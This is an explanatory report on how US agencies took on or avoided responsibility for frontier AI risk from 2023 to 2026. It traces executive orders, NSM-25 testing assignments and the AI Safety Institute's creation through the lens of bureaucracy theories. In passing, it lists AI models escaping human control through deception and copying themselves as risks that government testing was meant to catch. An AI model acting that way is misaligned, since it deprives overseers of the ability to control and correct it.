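# How US agencies claimed or avoided responsibility for AI safety and security, 2023 to 2025

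## What counts as claiming a risk, and what theories of bureaucracy predict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these models, and until 2023 no federal agency had the job of judging how dangerous they were. Specific federal agencies are responsible for other hazardous technologies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress had passed no law making an agency similarly responsible for frontier AI.

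President Biden's executive order of October 2023, EO 14110, gave AI tasks to agencies across the government, and his national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, divided the testing of frontier models among several of them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The agencies faced the same technology, presidents and Congress, yet they behaved differently. Some sought responsibility for AI risks, while others took only the part that resembled their existing work or showed more interest in using AI than in judging its dangers.

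Seven cases cover the range of agency responses: the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, Commerce's export-control bureau, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department, the Defense Department's AI office, the National Security Agency, and a group of agencies that kept to existing law or stepped back. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether agencies choose their roles or politicians choose for them, and their theories give conflicting predictions for frontier AI. Testing those predictions requires fixed definitions and a common way of describing each case.

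### Four terms

Frontier risk is large-scale harm that could come from the abilities of frontier AI itself. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent poses a frontier risk. A narrower harm is one that an agency already handled before frontier AI. For example, a bank whose software rejects loan applicants because of their race breaks a law that regulators have long enforced.

A single subject can also include both frontier risks and narrower harms. A blackout caused by faulty control software in the power grid is a narrower harm, of a kind that engineers and regulators have dealt with for decades. If a model gives a small group of attackers the skill to black out the grid, that is a frontier risk, because the danger comes from the model's own abilities. An agency can therefore work hard on "AI and the grid" without addressing frontier risk.

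An agency claims a risk when it seeks responsibility for it by asking for money or authority, creating an office, or acting before anyone tells it to. For example, Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, traced how the FDA in earlier decades came to assert authority over four new technologies, including gene therapy and human cloning. An assignment is a task that the president or Congress gives to an agency, whether or not the agency wanted it. In NSM-25, for example, the president assigned specific kinds of model testing to particular agencies.

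Claims and assignments are hard to tell apart in practice because officials often help draft the orders that later give them tasks. An agency may therefore have sought a task that it was formally assigned. The best way to distinguish the two is to check the dates and any record of what the agency asked for beforehand.

Saying that an "agency" wants something is also shorthand, usually for what the people at the top want. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) describes how the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted officials into three groups: operators, who do the front-line work, managers, who absorb political shocks, and executives, who guard the organisation's turf, meaning the tasks it treats as its own. Executives make most claims of responsibility for a risk. Many federal executives are political appointees, which makes it harder to separate an agency's ambitions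 from those of the president who appointed its head.

### Five measures for every case

Scholars disagree about how to find out what officials want. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, interviewed 77 serving and retired senior British civil servants, and defended the method against the objection that people misremember their reasons or lie about them. The scholar they were criticising, Patrick Dunleavy, had worked almost entirely from budget figures. Both kinds of evidence have obvious weaknesses. It seems safest to start from what agencies did and asked for, and to use officials' explanations as support. Five measures do this:

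1. The scope of risk that the agency named. General talk of "AI risks" may refer to biased hiring software. The stronger sign is a plan or request that names CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), major cyberattacks or loss of human control.
2. Whether it acted before or after an assignment. Acting first is good evidence of a claim. Once an order exists, the evidence lies in whether the agency did more than the order required, or less.
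3. The money and authority it sought. Requests to Congress normally pass through the White House budget office, so a published request reflects what the president's staff would allow as well as what the agency wanted. Authority here includes the power to compel companies to do something, which matters more than money for some roles.
4. The money and authority it obtained. An agency that asked for a great deal and got little is a different case from one that received a role it never requested.
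5. What it did. Testing a model before its developer releases it counts for more than announcing a plan to test.

The measures do not add up to a single score. An agency might name every catastrophic risk on the list and do nothing about any of them, and an average would hide the difference between what it named and what it did.

The third measure needs to separate money an agency spends on its own staff and operations from money it passes on to others. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, complained that earlier writers switched between these meanings of "budget" without noticing. An agency's officials benefit much less from $100 million that goes directly to university researchers than from $100 million for the agency's own laboratory.

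### Six explanations

The economist Niskanen (1968) gave the simplest account in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, arguing that officials seek bigger budgets. He listed what a senior official might care about, including salary, reputation, power, patronage and ease of managing the bureau, and argued that all of them increase with the bureau's total budget. Even an official who only wants to serve the public does better with more money. Niskanen also expected bureaus to work hard to promote demand for their own services. If he was right, rising alarm about frontier AI was an opportunity, and we would expect every agency with a plausible connection to the subject to have asked for funds to address it. An agency that turned down funded AI work would be evidence against his theory.

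Niskanen himself came to doubt this version. In 1975, according to Weimer's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), he replaced the total budget with the "discretionary budget", which is the difference between what a bureau receives and the least it could spend to produce its output. A small agency would want a task that brings just enough money to pay for itself under the 1968 version, because its total budget grows, but would value the task less under the 1975 version, because it leaves no slack. Weimer calls the model's empirical record mixed, partly because results depend on what one assumes about the legislators who oversee the bureau.

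Dunleavy thought that officials care more about the quality of their work than the size of their agency. In his "bureau-shaping" model, as Marsh and colleagues set it out, senior officials like advising on policy and dislike running large routine operations, so they will give operations away even if that shrinks their budgets. Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, adds that the incentives vary with the type of agency: top officials in defence may still push for too much, while those in welfare may cut too far. For frontier AI, the model points towards small expert offices close to the White House. It predicts that officials would have sought to evaluate new AI systems and advise the president, and left licensing and inspections to others. A senior official who fought to run a large inspectorate would be evidence against the model.

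To confirm bureau-shaping, it is not enough to find a small, prestigious AI office; there must also be evidence that officials pushed for it to take that form. From 1988 the UK government moved much of its routine administration into separate executive agencies, which seems to be what Dunleavy's officials would want. But in the British interviews, Marsh and colleagues found that politicians had played the major part in creating the agencies, and that senior civil servants ended up doing more management than before.

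Wilson argued that agencies value autonomy, the freedom to do their main work without rivals, vetoes or outside direction, more than size. His book *Bureaucracy* (1989) offers executives rules for keeping it, several of which are quoted in *Friend or Foe?*, Busuioc's study of European police and border agencies. Executives should seek tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to perform theirs, be wary of joint ventures, and avoid new tasks far from the heart of their mission. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) repeats Wilson's example of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which resisted joining narcotics investigations even though the work was close to its own and could have enlarged its budget. A new task can blur an agency's sense of mission, create more ways to fail, and make the agency answer to more congressional committees.

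In 2023 Wilson's rules gave conflicting predictions about frontier risk. No other agency owned it, which was a reason to seek it, but it was far from most agencies' work, which was a reason to avoid it. This conflict makes the theory hard to test, though it probably fits Wilson's own view, since davekasten's review on LessWrong notes that he rejected the idea that agencies maximise any single shared quantity. His theory predicts more clearly that an agency that guards its autonomy will avoid a role that it must share with rivals and that outsiders can veto. If an agency pressed for such a role when it could have avoided it, Wilson's account fails for that case.

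The reputation-based explanation comes from Daniel Carpenter, whose *Reputation and Power* (2010) is a history of the FDA. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* summarises his argument that the agency became powerful because the public admired it, Congress respected it, drug companies feared it and scientists broadly accepted its judgement. Carpenter's definition of reputation, which Busuioc quotes, is more specific than a good name and refers to beliefs about an organisation's "unique or separable capacities, roles, and obligations". An agency protects its reputation by doing something no other body can do as well, and by not failing at it in public.

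Maor therefore predicts that a regulator is most likely to announce that it has authority over a new technology when new information shows the harm could be serious, or when a rival either tries to formalise its own authority or fails to do so despite an official requirement. Claims over frontier AI should then cluster after alarming test results or another agency's move. A claim without either trigger would count against the explanation, and so would an agency's silence while a rival took over work that the agency considered its speciality. Maor's evidence only partly supports the prediction, because all four cases ended with the FDA making a claim and so don't show how often the same triggers led a regulator to keep quiet.

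Morton Halperin, drawing on US foreign and defence policy, argues that agencies claim work that fits their core mission. *Bureaucratic politics and foreign policy* (Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, 2nd edition, 2006), which has a chapter on organisational interests, calls this core an agency's "essence": what its dominant group thinks its missions and capabilities ought to be. Work can be technically similar to what an agency does and still fall outside its essence. Moving troops and equipment is plainly naval and air force work, yet, as Ting notes, the Navy has historically neglected sealift and the Air Force has neglected airlift. On this account, a measurement laboratory should welcome model testing, a military department should want AI that helps it fight, and an intelligence agency should take on the work that concerns codes and computer networks. An agency that sought responsibility for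 a frontier risk remote from its core would be a counterexample.

Halperin's explanation can easily become circular, because when an agency takes a task, an analyst can always decide afterwards that the task was part of its essence. Ting makes much the same complaint about Wilson's "sense of mission". An analyst can avoid this by defining each agency's essence from evidence older than 2023, such as its founding law and the work that occupied most of its staff.

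Terry Moe doubted that agencies' wishes matter much. In his 1989 chapter "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", he argued that interest groups and legislators decide where a task goes with future political fights in mind. Ting gives the example of a coalition that shields a programme from later attack by placing it in a friendly department or an independent commission. If Moe is right, the roles of the seven agencies should follow changes in the White House and Congress, largely regardless of what officials had asked for. An agency that built its role before politicians took an interest, or kept that role after they turned against it, would be evidence against his view.

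Ting's own model extends Moe's point to a legislature that must assign two tasks to either one agency or two. If an agency would rather do less than the legislature wants, giving it both tasks can help, because the legislature can offer a disproportionate reward for success on both, which gives the agency more reason to work at each. In the other cases, separate agencies prevent money for one task from being spent on the other. A reluctant agency may therefore end up with more to do, so holding a task is poor evidence that an agency wanted it. This caution still applies to the AI cases, although presidents made many of those assignments and Ting's model leaves presidents out.

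Wilson's, Carpenter's and Halperin's theories are all consistent with an agency taking on the part of frontier risk closest to its existing work. Their predictions differ when responsibility for a task is contested. Halperin expects officials to defend a task they see as central, even if the fight harms them. Wilson expects them to prefer a smaller job that they don't have to share, and Carpenter expects them to consider first who is watching and how likely a public failure is.

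### An underfunded agency and a contested job

The sharpest disagreement is between budget-seeking and autonomy, and Niskanen's own figures show how strong the pull of money should be. Let *Q* be the bureau's output. The value of one more unit to those who consume it starts at *a* = 200 and falls by *b* = 1 with each unit. The lowest possible average cost starts at *c* = 75 and rises by *d* = 0.25 per unit. The most that the bureau can obtain for its whole output, and the least that the output can cost, are:

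Budget = *aQ* − *bQ*²/2

Cost = *cQ* + *dQ*²

A competitive industry would produce 100 units. The bureau offers its whole output for a lump sum instead of selling by the unit, so it can use the surplus from the early, valuable units to pay for later ones that cost more than they are worth. It expands until its budget equals its total cost, at *Q* = 2(*a* − *c*)/(*b* + 2*d*), or about 167 units and a budget of about 19,400.

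Suppose public alarm raises the amount people will pay for the first unit by 10 percent, to 220. The same formula then gives about 193 units and a budget of about 23,800, which is 23 percent higher than before. This bureau's budget only just covers its costs, so new demand is its best hope of growth. An underfunded agency in this position should be eager to take on the frontier AI job.

If the same agency is a small laboratory with a long record of technical work that nobody in politics objects to, Wilson's theory predicts that its executives will refuse to test frontier models or ask to do less of the testing. The work would bring the laboratory rivals in the intelligence agencies, companies that resent the tests, and perhaps a political party that wants to end the whole programme. Those opponents could then attack the laboratory's older work too, and a bigger budget would do little to make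 up for that.

| The job on offer | If officials seek budgets | If officials guard autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Funded, uncontested | Take it | Take it if it is close to existing work |
| Funded, contested | Take it | Refuse, or ask for a narrower part |
| Unfunded, uncontested | Ask for money first | Take it if that keeps a rival out |
| Unfunded, contested | Refuse | Refuse |

The second row gives the cleanest test, but its evidence still needs careful reading because an agency under a presidential order can hardly announce that it refuses. It is more likely to show reluctance by missing deadlines, reading the order narrowly or leaving the new task out of its budget request. If an agency accepted the job while both parties still approved of it, that does not show that it would accept political opposition in exchange for money. Its next budget request after the opposition appeared is better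 evidence.

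## What the White House assigned to each agency

We need to know what the White House ordered each agency to do before we can judge whether the agency claimed more responsibility for AI risk than it was assigned, or avoided some of its own. Two presidents changed those orders several times between October 2023 and June 2026.

### EO 14110 and its deadlines

The official text of EO 14110, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers subjects from visas to housing. Most of the tasks that concern frontier risk are in section 4. They apply mainly to what Biden called "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified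 to do so. His examples were helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

The main security tasks were as follows, with deadlines counted from 30 October 2023.

| Agency | Section | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce | 4.1(a) | Write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming | 270 days |
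| Commerce | 4.2(a) | Make companies report on their largest models and computing clusters | 90 days |
| Energy | 4.1(b) | Plan and build tools for testing models | 270 days |
| Homeland Security | 4.3(a)(iii) | Write AI guidance for critical infrastructure | 180 days |
| Homeland Security | 4.3(a)(v) | Set up an AI Safety and Security Board | None |
| Homeland Security | 4.4(a)(i) | Report on the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons | 180 days |
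| Defense and Homeland Security | 4.3(b) | Try out AI for finding flaws in government software | 180 days |
| Defense | 4.4(a)(ii) | Commission an outside study of AI and biosecurity | 120 days |
| Defense | 10.2(h) | Report on gaps in AI talent for national defence | 180 days |

NIST is the government's measurement laboratory, and its main task was to write guidance. It had to extend two existing frameworks to generative AI, start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, and produce guidelines that developers could use to red-team their own models. Biden's order did not ask NIST to test models itself, and it did not mention an AI safety institute. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, says the Biden administration created the Institute in 2023. Since the order did not require the Institute, its creation may count as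 Commerce claiming responsibility, depending on who proposed it.

Commerce also received the strongest legal power in the order. The order required the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their red-team results. Until NIST's guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on specific dangers, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Biden didn't name a bureau to run the reporting, so the department could choose one. The section did not give Commerce the power to delay a model's release.

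The Energy Department's assignment was closer to actual testing. It had to develop safeguards against nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, and tools to detect whether a model's output could pose one. The tools also had to work on the somewhat stronger models expected soon. Section 5.2(g) required the energy secretary to set up an office to coordinate AI work across the department and its 17 national laboratories. The office's existence is therefore poor evidence of the department's ambition, unless the department had asked for it or gave it a bigger job than the order did.

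Most of Homeland Security's work concerned critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Agencies responsible for each sector had 90 days to send the department an assessment of how AI might make their systems more vulnerable. Despite its broad name, the AI Safety and Security Board was also limited to advising on the use of AI in infrastructure. But for the CBRN report, Biden asked the homeland security secretary to identify the kinds of model that might pose CBRN risks and to recommend ways of regulating their training, release and use. This gave the department a strong opening to seek authority over frontier AI, if it wanted that authority.

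The Defense Department received very little work on frontier risk. Its closest assignment was the biosecurity study, but the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine would carry it out, so most of the money and expertise would be outside the department. Biden left military and intelligence uses of AI to a later memorandum. He assigned no task by name to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

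The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Biden only "encouraged" them to consider using their existing powers. They could do nothing without disobeying an instruction, so any action they took was closer to a free choice.

The order also came without new money, so most of these jobs began unfunded. Agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning funds that Congress had approved. An agency that behaved as Niskanen expected would have asked for money before doing much.

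### How NSM-25 divided the testing

EO 14110 gave officials until 26 July 2024 to send the president a draft national security memorandum on AI. Biden signed the final version, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), on 24 October. It divided the testing of frontier models among agencies by type of risk and by whether the work involved classified information.

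| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The Institute | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy | Energy |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The Institute | Energy to run a pilot; Energy, Homeland Security and the Institute to plan further work |
| Models acting on their own | The Institute | No agency named |

The Institute, by then a named part of NIST, became the government's "primary" point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. It had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, provided the companies cooperated. It also had to write guidance for developers and report to the president every year. Other agencies that tested models had to send it their results within 30 days of finishing, subject to secrecy rules.

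The NSA, working through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of whether a model could assist cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Biden's wording was slightly softer for Energy, which had to "seek to develop" the ability to run such tests.

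The White House divided responsibility for chemical and biological risk among several agencies. The Institute would lead the unclassified tests, and Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project for classified ones. Energy, Homeland Security and the Institute had 210 days to agree on a plan for future classified work, in consultation with the Defense Department. Homeland Security was also to supply information about threats and help interpret results, a smaller role than it had a year earlier, when Biden asked it to lead the government's evaluation of CBRN misuse.

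Biden assigned the risk of losing human control of AI only to the Institute. He asked it to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, but gave no defence or intelligence agency a matching classified task. Any action other agencies took on this risk can therefore be treated as voluntary.

The memorandum's assignments to the Defense Department mostly concerned the government's own use of AI. The department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would jointly lead a group of senior AI officials who would try to align the rules for AI in national security systems. The Commerce Department was not among the group's founding members.

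### Who would have handled a nuclear warning

Suppose that in the spring of 2025 a company was about to release a model and noticed that it gave worryingly good answers about the design of nuclear weapons. Under NSM-25, the case would have gone roughly like this:

1. The company would contact the Institute, which handled the government's relations with developers on testing.
2. The Institute would pass the nuclear question to Energy. It could still test the model for cyber, chemical and biological dangers.
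3. The company would make the model available to the NNSA in a suitably secure form. The NNSA would then have 30 days to complete an initial evaluation, testing the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after extra training to bring out more of its abilities.
4. Energy would have another 30 days to share its results with the Institute, leaving out anything the Institute's staff could not lawfully see.
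5. If Energy concluded that the model could seriously harm public safety, the Institute would tell the company and pass on any advice about reducing the danger.

The Energy Department would test the model, and the Institute would speak to its developer. Up to 60 days could pass between the NNSA receiving the model and the Institute receiving the results, although officials could move faster in an emergency. The Institute might also have to pass on a warning from the department without being able to fully explain it, because the evidence was secret.

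NSM-25 did not let any agency make the company hand over the model or hold back its release. Energy had to report to the president at least once a year on whether its findings called for corrective action, but it could only recommend that action. Wilson's theory suggests that neither agency would have liked the arrangement much. Energy was responsible for the technical work but had to leave the relationship with the company to the Institute, which depended on Energy for the findings.

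### What the January 2025 revocation left standing

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump cancelled EO 14110 and 77 other Biden actions through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This came too late to prevent most of the work in the first table, whose last deadline had passed six months earlier. It mainly affected continuing duties. Commerce lost the presidential instruction to collect reports from developers, and Homeland Security lost the instruction for the yearly infrastructure assessments and its advisory board.

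Cancelling the order did not abolish the Institute, which the order had never named, or automatically withdraw what agencies had already published. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order set up a case-by-case review in which White House advisers and agency heads would look for actions taken under the Biden order that conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or cancel those actions where the law allowed.

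NSM-25 was not on the list of cancelled documents. Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to cancel. NSM-25 remained formally in force for another 16 months, although it took its definitions from a cancelled order. Every deadline it set for model testing fell after Biden had left office, the earliest on 21 February 2025. Agencies therefore had to decide how much effort to put into Biden's instructions while the new White House was reviewing them. Their actions in those months are better evidence of their own priorities than their actions in 2024, though fear of displeasing the new president could also explain inaction.

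### The Action Plan's new division of tasks

In June 2025, before the White House had finished its own plan, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave it six tasks, which the House Science Committee lists. CAISI would remain industry's main contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with companies, run unclassified evaluations, compare American and foreign systems, coordinate with other agencies, and work with NIST on standards. The committee's examples of risks include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not autonomous behaviour, which Biden had included.

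Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. It recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies that had expertise in cyberattacks and in CBRN weapons and explosives (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, a plain-text copy). The plan made no exception for nuclear risk, so on paper it expanded CAISI's role and reduced Energy's. But these were only "recommended policy actions", and NSM-25 still gave Energy the lead on nuclear testing. On the day of the plan's release, Bullock wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that its value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did.

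Other agencies' parts changed more clearly:

- **Homeland Security** would lead a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats among infrastructure operators, and would issue guidance on AI vulnerabilities. It had no named part in testing models for CBRN risk.
- **Energy** would help to build testbeds and the science of evaluation, and would share in gathering intelligence on foreign frontier projects.
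- **The Defense Department** would mostly adopt AI faster, for example by automating routine work and securing priority access to computing power in an emergency. Its research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.
- **Commerce's export-control work** would expand, with new controls on parts of chipmaking equipment and closer checks on where advanced chips ended up. The plan did not revive compulsory reporting by developers.
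- **The FTC** would face a review of investigations begun under Biden, to make sure that they did not "unduly burden" AI innovation.

Loss of control therefore remained in the plan mainly as a research problem. The passage on testing frontier models for national security risks does not mention it.

### The directive that replaced NSM-25

Trump cancelled NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it and "associated guidance". This ended the presidential instructions that had made Commerce the companies' main contact, given the NSA and Energy their testing roles, and required agencies to send their results to the Institute.

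The public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent division of labour for frontier risk. It is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly and ensuring it is reliable there. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, gives two reasons for dropping NSM-25: it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates", and it had encouraged dependence on single suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, discusses the second reason in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, arguing that the directive's purpose is to manage the government's dependence on privately owned AI.

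The new tasks went largely to defence and intelligence agencies. Within 120 days, the NSA, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department (by then the Department of War) had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and other attacks, which could include joint red-teaming. The defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence also had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. These tests seem meant to check whether a system is fit for government use, rather than whether a public model would help a stranger build a weapon. Energy's own task was to develop ways to apply AI to national security through its Genesis Mission.

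Trump did not address the memorandum to any Commerce official, and the public text gives the department no task. The memorandum differs most from the Action Plan on protecting AI companies. In July 2025, the plan called for the Defense Department, Homeland Security and CAISI to lead that work with other parts of the intelligence community. Eleven months later, the memorandum did not include Homeland Security or CAISI among the agencies responsible for the new partnerships.

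CAISI kept part of its role because Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan's recommendations still stood. The public text supports only limited conclusions, because NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign further testing, and Executive Order 14409 separately bears on the NSA's role.

### Did agencies write their own assignments?

Agencies had a chance to influence NSM-25 because EO 14110 required an interagency process to draft it, overseen by the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy. There seems to be no public record of what each agency asked for, so the evidence of their influence comes from the wording and the dates.

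The limits on the Institute are the wording that most suggests lobbying by agencies protecting their own authority. Biden gave the Institute the lead on unclassified testing but excluded nuclear risk in the same sentence. He also confirmed that other agencies could test models they were thinking of buying, and he kept the Institute out of judging whether a model was suitable for national security use. But a careful White House lawyer might have added these limits without any lobbying, since the Atomic Energy Act already restricts access to nuclear weapons data and agencies would expect to check what they buy.

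Timing is somewhat better evidence, and it points to Commerce, which twice acted before a presidential document confirmed much of what it had done. The Institute existed for most of a year before Biden gave it a role in NSM-25, and in 2025 Lutnick set out CAISI's tasks the month before the Action Plan put it in charge of evaluating frontier models. Still, each commerce secretary was the president's appointee and may have been carrying out something already settled with the White House.

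Agencies were less certain to have a say under Trump. Executive Order 14179 assigned three White House advisers to draft the Action Plan in coordination with other presidential staff and the budget director. Two of the three, the science and national security advisers, could decide which agencies to involve.

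## The AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology

The Commerce Department created the Institute before any presidential document mentioned it, and housed it in NIST, which develops measurement methods, technical standards and cybersecurity guidelines. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* quotes NIST's official mission, which is to promote American "innovation and industrial competitiveness" through that work. NIST has almost no power over companies. It cannot license a product or stop its sale, and companies follow its guidance because they find it useful or because another body requires it.

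In some ways NIST was a likely agency to assess frontier AI risk. Testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen is a measurement problem, because someone has to choose the tasks, check how well people do without the model, and estimate the error. NIST had also published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. A company may also be more willing to share an unreleased model with an agency that can't punish the company for the results.

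NIST's scientists mostly measure things that already exist and that other laboratories can measure again. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", and that testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was uncharted territory. NIST's mission is to promote American industry, so it might also find it awkward to report that an American company's best product was dangerous.

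### Who proposed it

According to the Commerce Department, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo unveiled the Institute in Britain around the time of the AI Safety Summit in early November 2023. Biden had signed EO 14110 days earlier. The Commerce Department's (2023) announcement gave the Institute a scope broad enough to cover both faked videos and biological weapons. The Institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide places where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks and address known impacts", and work with the similar institute that Britain was setting up.

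The public record does not seem to show who first suggested the Institute. The Commerce Department later wrote in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* that it had acted at Biden's direction to support the work his order gave the department. Other sources, including Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), credit the order, although the order never mentions an institute. The idea could have come from Raimondo's office or the White House, and the summit gave both a reason to want something to announce.

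Nothing suggests that the Institute came from NIST's laboratories. In MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, says she is "thrilled that NIST is taking on this critical role". Locascio was a scientist, but she was also an under secretary of commerce and a presidential appointee, so her enthusiasm is weak evidence of what career staff wanted. At the Institute's first workshop, on 17 November, NIST (2023) presented the new work as part of a long tradition of collaboration on "trustworthy AI" and pointed to its existing risk framework.

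### The people Raimondo hired

Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer in February 2024. Five more leaders followed in April, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", concentrating on abilities that mattered for national security. Biden's order had asked NIST for guidelines and benchmarks, so this testing went beyond what the order required. It is the earliest clear sign that Commerce was claiming responsibility for the risks of frontier AI.

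Christiano had spent his career on that subject. At OpenAI he had run the team working to make language models follow human intentions, and had helped develop the now standard method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose model-testing project became METR, an independent evaluator. Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, was the only one of the five people in the April announcement whose official biography included earlier work at NIST, and he joined from a White House office. The others came from universities, non-profits and another part of Commerce.

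In May 2024, as governments met in Seoul for a second AI summit, Raimondo published a strategy for the Institute and announced a global network of similar bodies. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* also says that the Institute had recently set up a presence in the San Francisco area, close to the companies whose models it hoped to test.

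### Objections from staff and Congress

VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that NIST employees were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that NIST would become less objective because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often prioritizes preventing catastrophes. One source said managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. The appointment had reportedly come directly from Raimondo.

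The report rested on at least two anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that anyone left. Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST employees who might be considering resignation and found none. Kaushik sympathised with the scientists' apprehension but also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the CBRN work in Biden's order. Some staff probably objected, but there is no way to tell how many.

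If the report was accurate, the employees were defending their idea of what the agency is for, as Halperin would expect. They may also have resented seeing a new office recruit while their own groups lost people. *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reports that Congress cut NIST's budget for 2024 and that Locascio had to freeze hiring, take fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes.

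Three months earlier, on 14 December 2023, members of Congress had raised a different objection. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Locascio with four subcommittee leaders about the Institute's planned research grants. According to VentureBeat, they complained that the process lacked transparency and that no competition for the money had been announced. Their main concern was a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with links to AI companies and effective altruism. The lawmakers were questioning how NIST was doing the work, and at least one of them wanted it to continue. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who signed the letter, later sponsored the bill to write the Institute's successor into law.

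### Ten million dollars and failing buildings

In March 2024 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the Institute. The president's budget request for 2025 sought an additional $47.7 million for NIST's AI work, some of which could have gone to the Institute. Locascio defended the request before the House Science Committee in May 2024. Because the request had passed through the White House, it shows that the administration wanted the work to grow, but not how far NIST would have pressed for that growth on its own.

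Lucas said at the hearing that NIST's resources were "spread exceptionally thin", and he worried that new duties might take attention away from its core programmes. Wilson gives agency heads similar advice about avoiding tasks far from their mission, but here the concern came from a congressman. Locascio, who should have resisted the role on Wilson's account, publicly welcomed it and asked for money to expand it.

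NIST already needed expensive repairs to its buildings. The National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) found that 63 percent of the research buildings on its two campuses did not meet the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. For at least five years, NIST's risk managers had ranked the state of its buildings as the greatest threat to its mission. *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (Blatt, 2023) announced the same findings for the Academies. Three years later, *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* (Vanek, 2026) reported a maintenance backlog of $678 million, of which the Institute's $10 million would have covered less than 2 percent.

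### Testing Claude and o1

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily signed agreements with the Institute in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the Institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with the UK institute.

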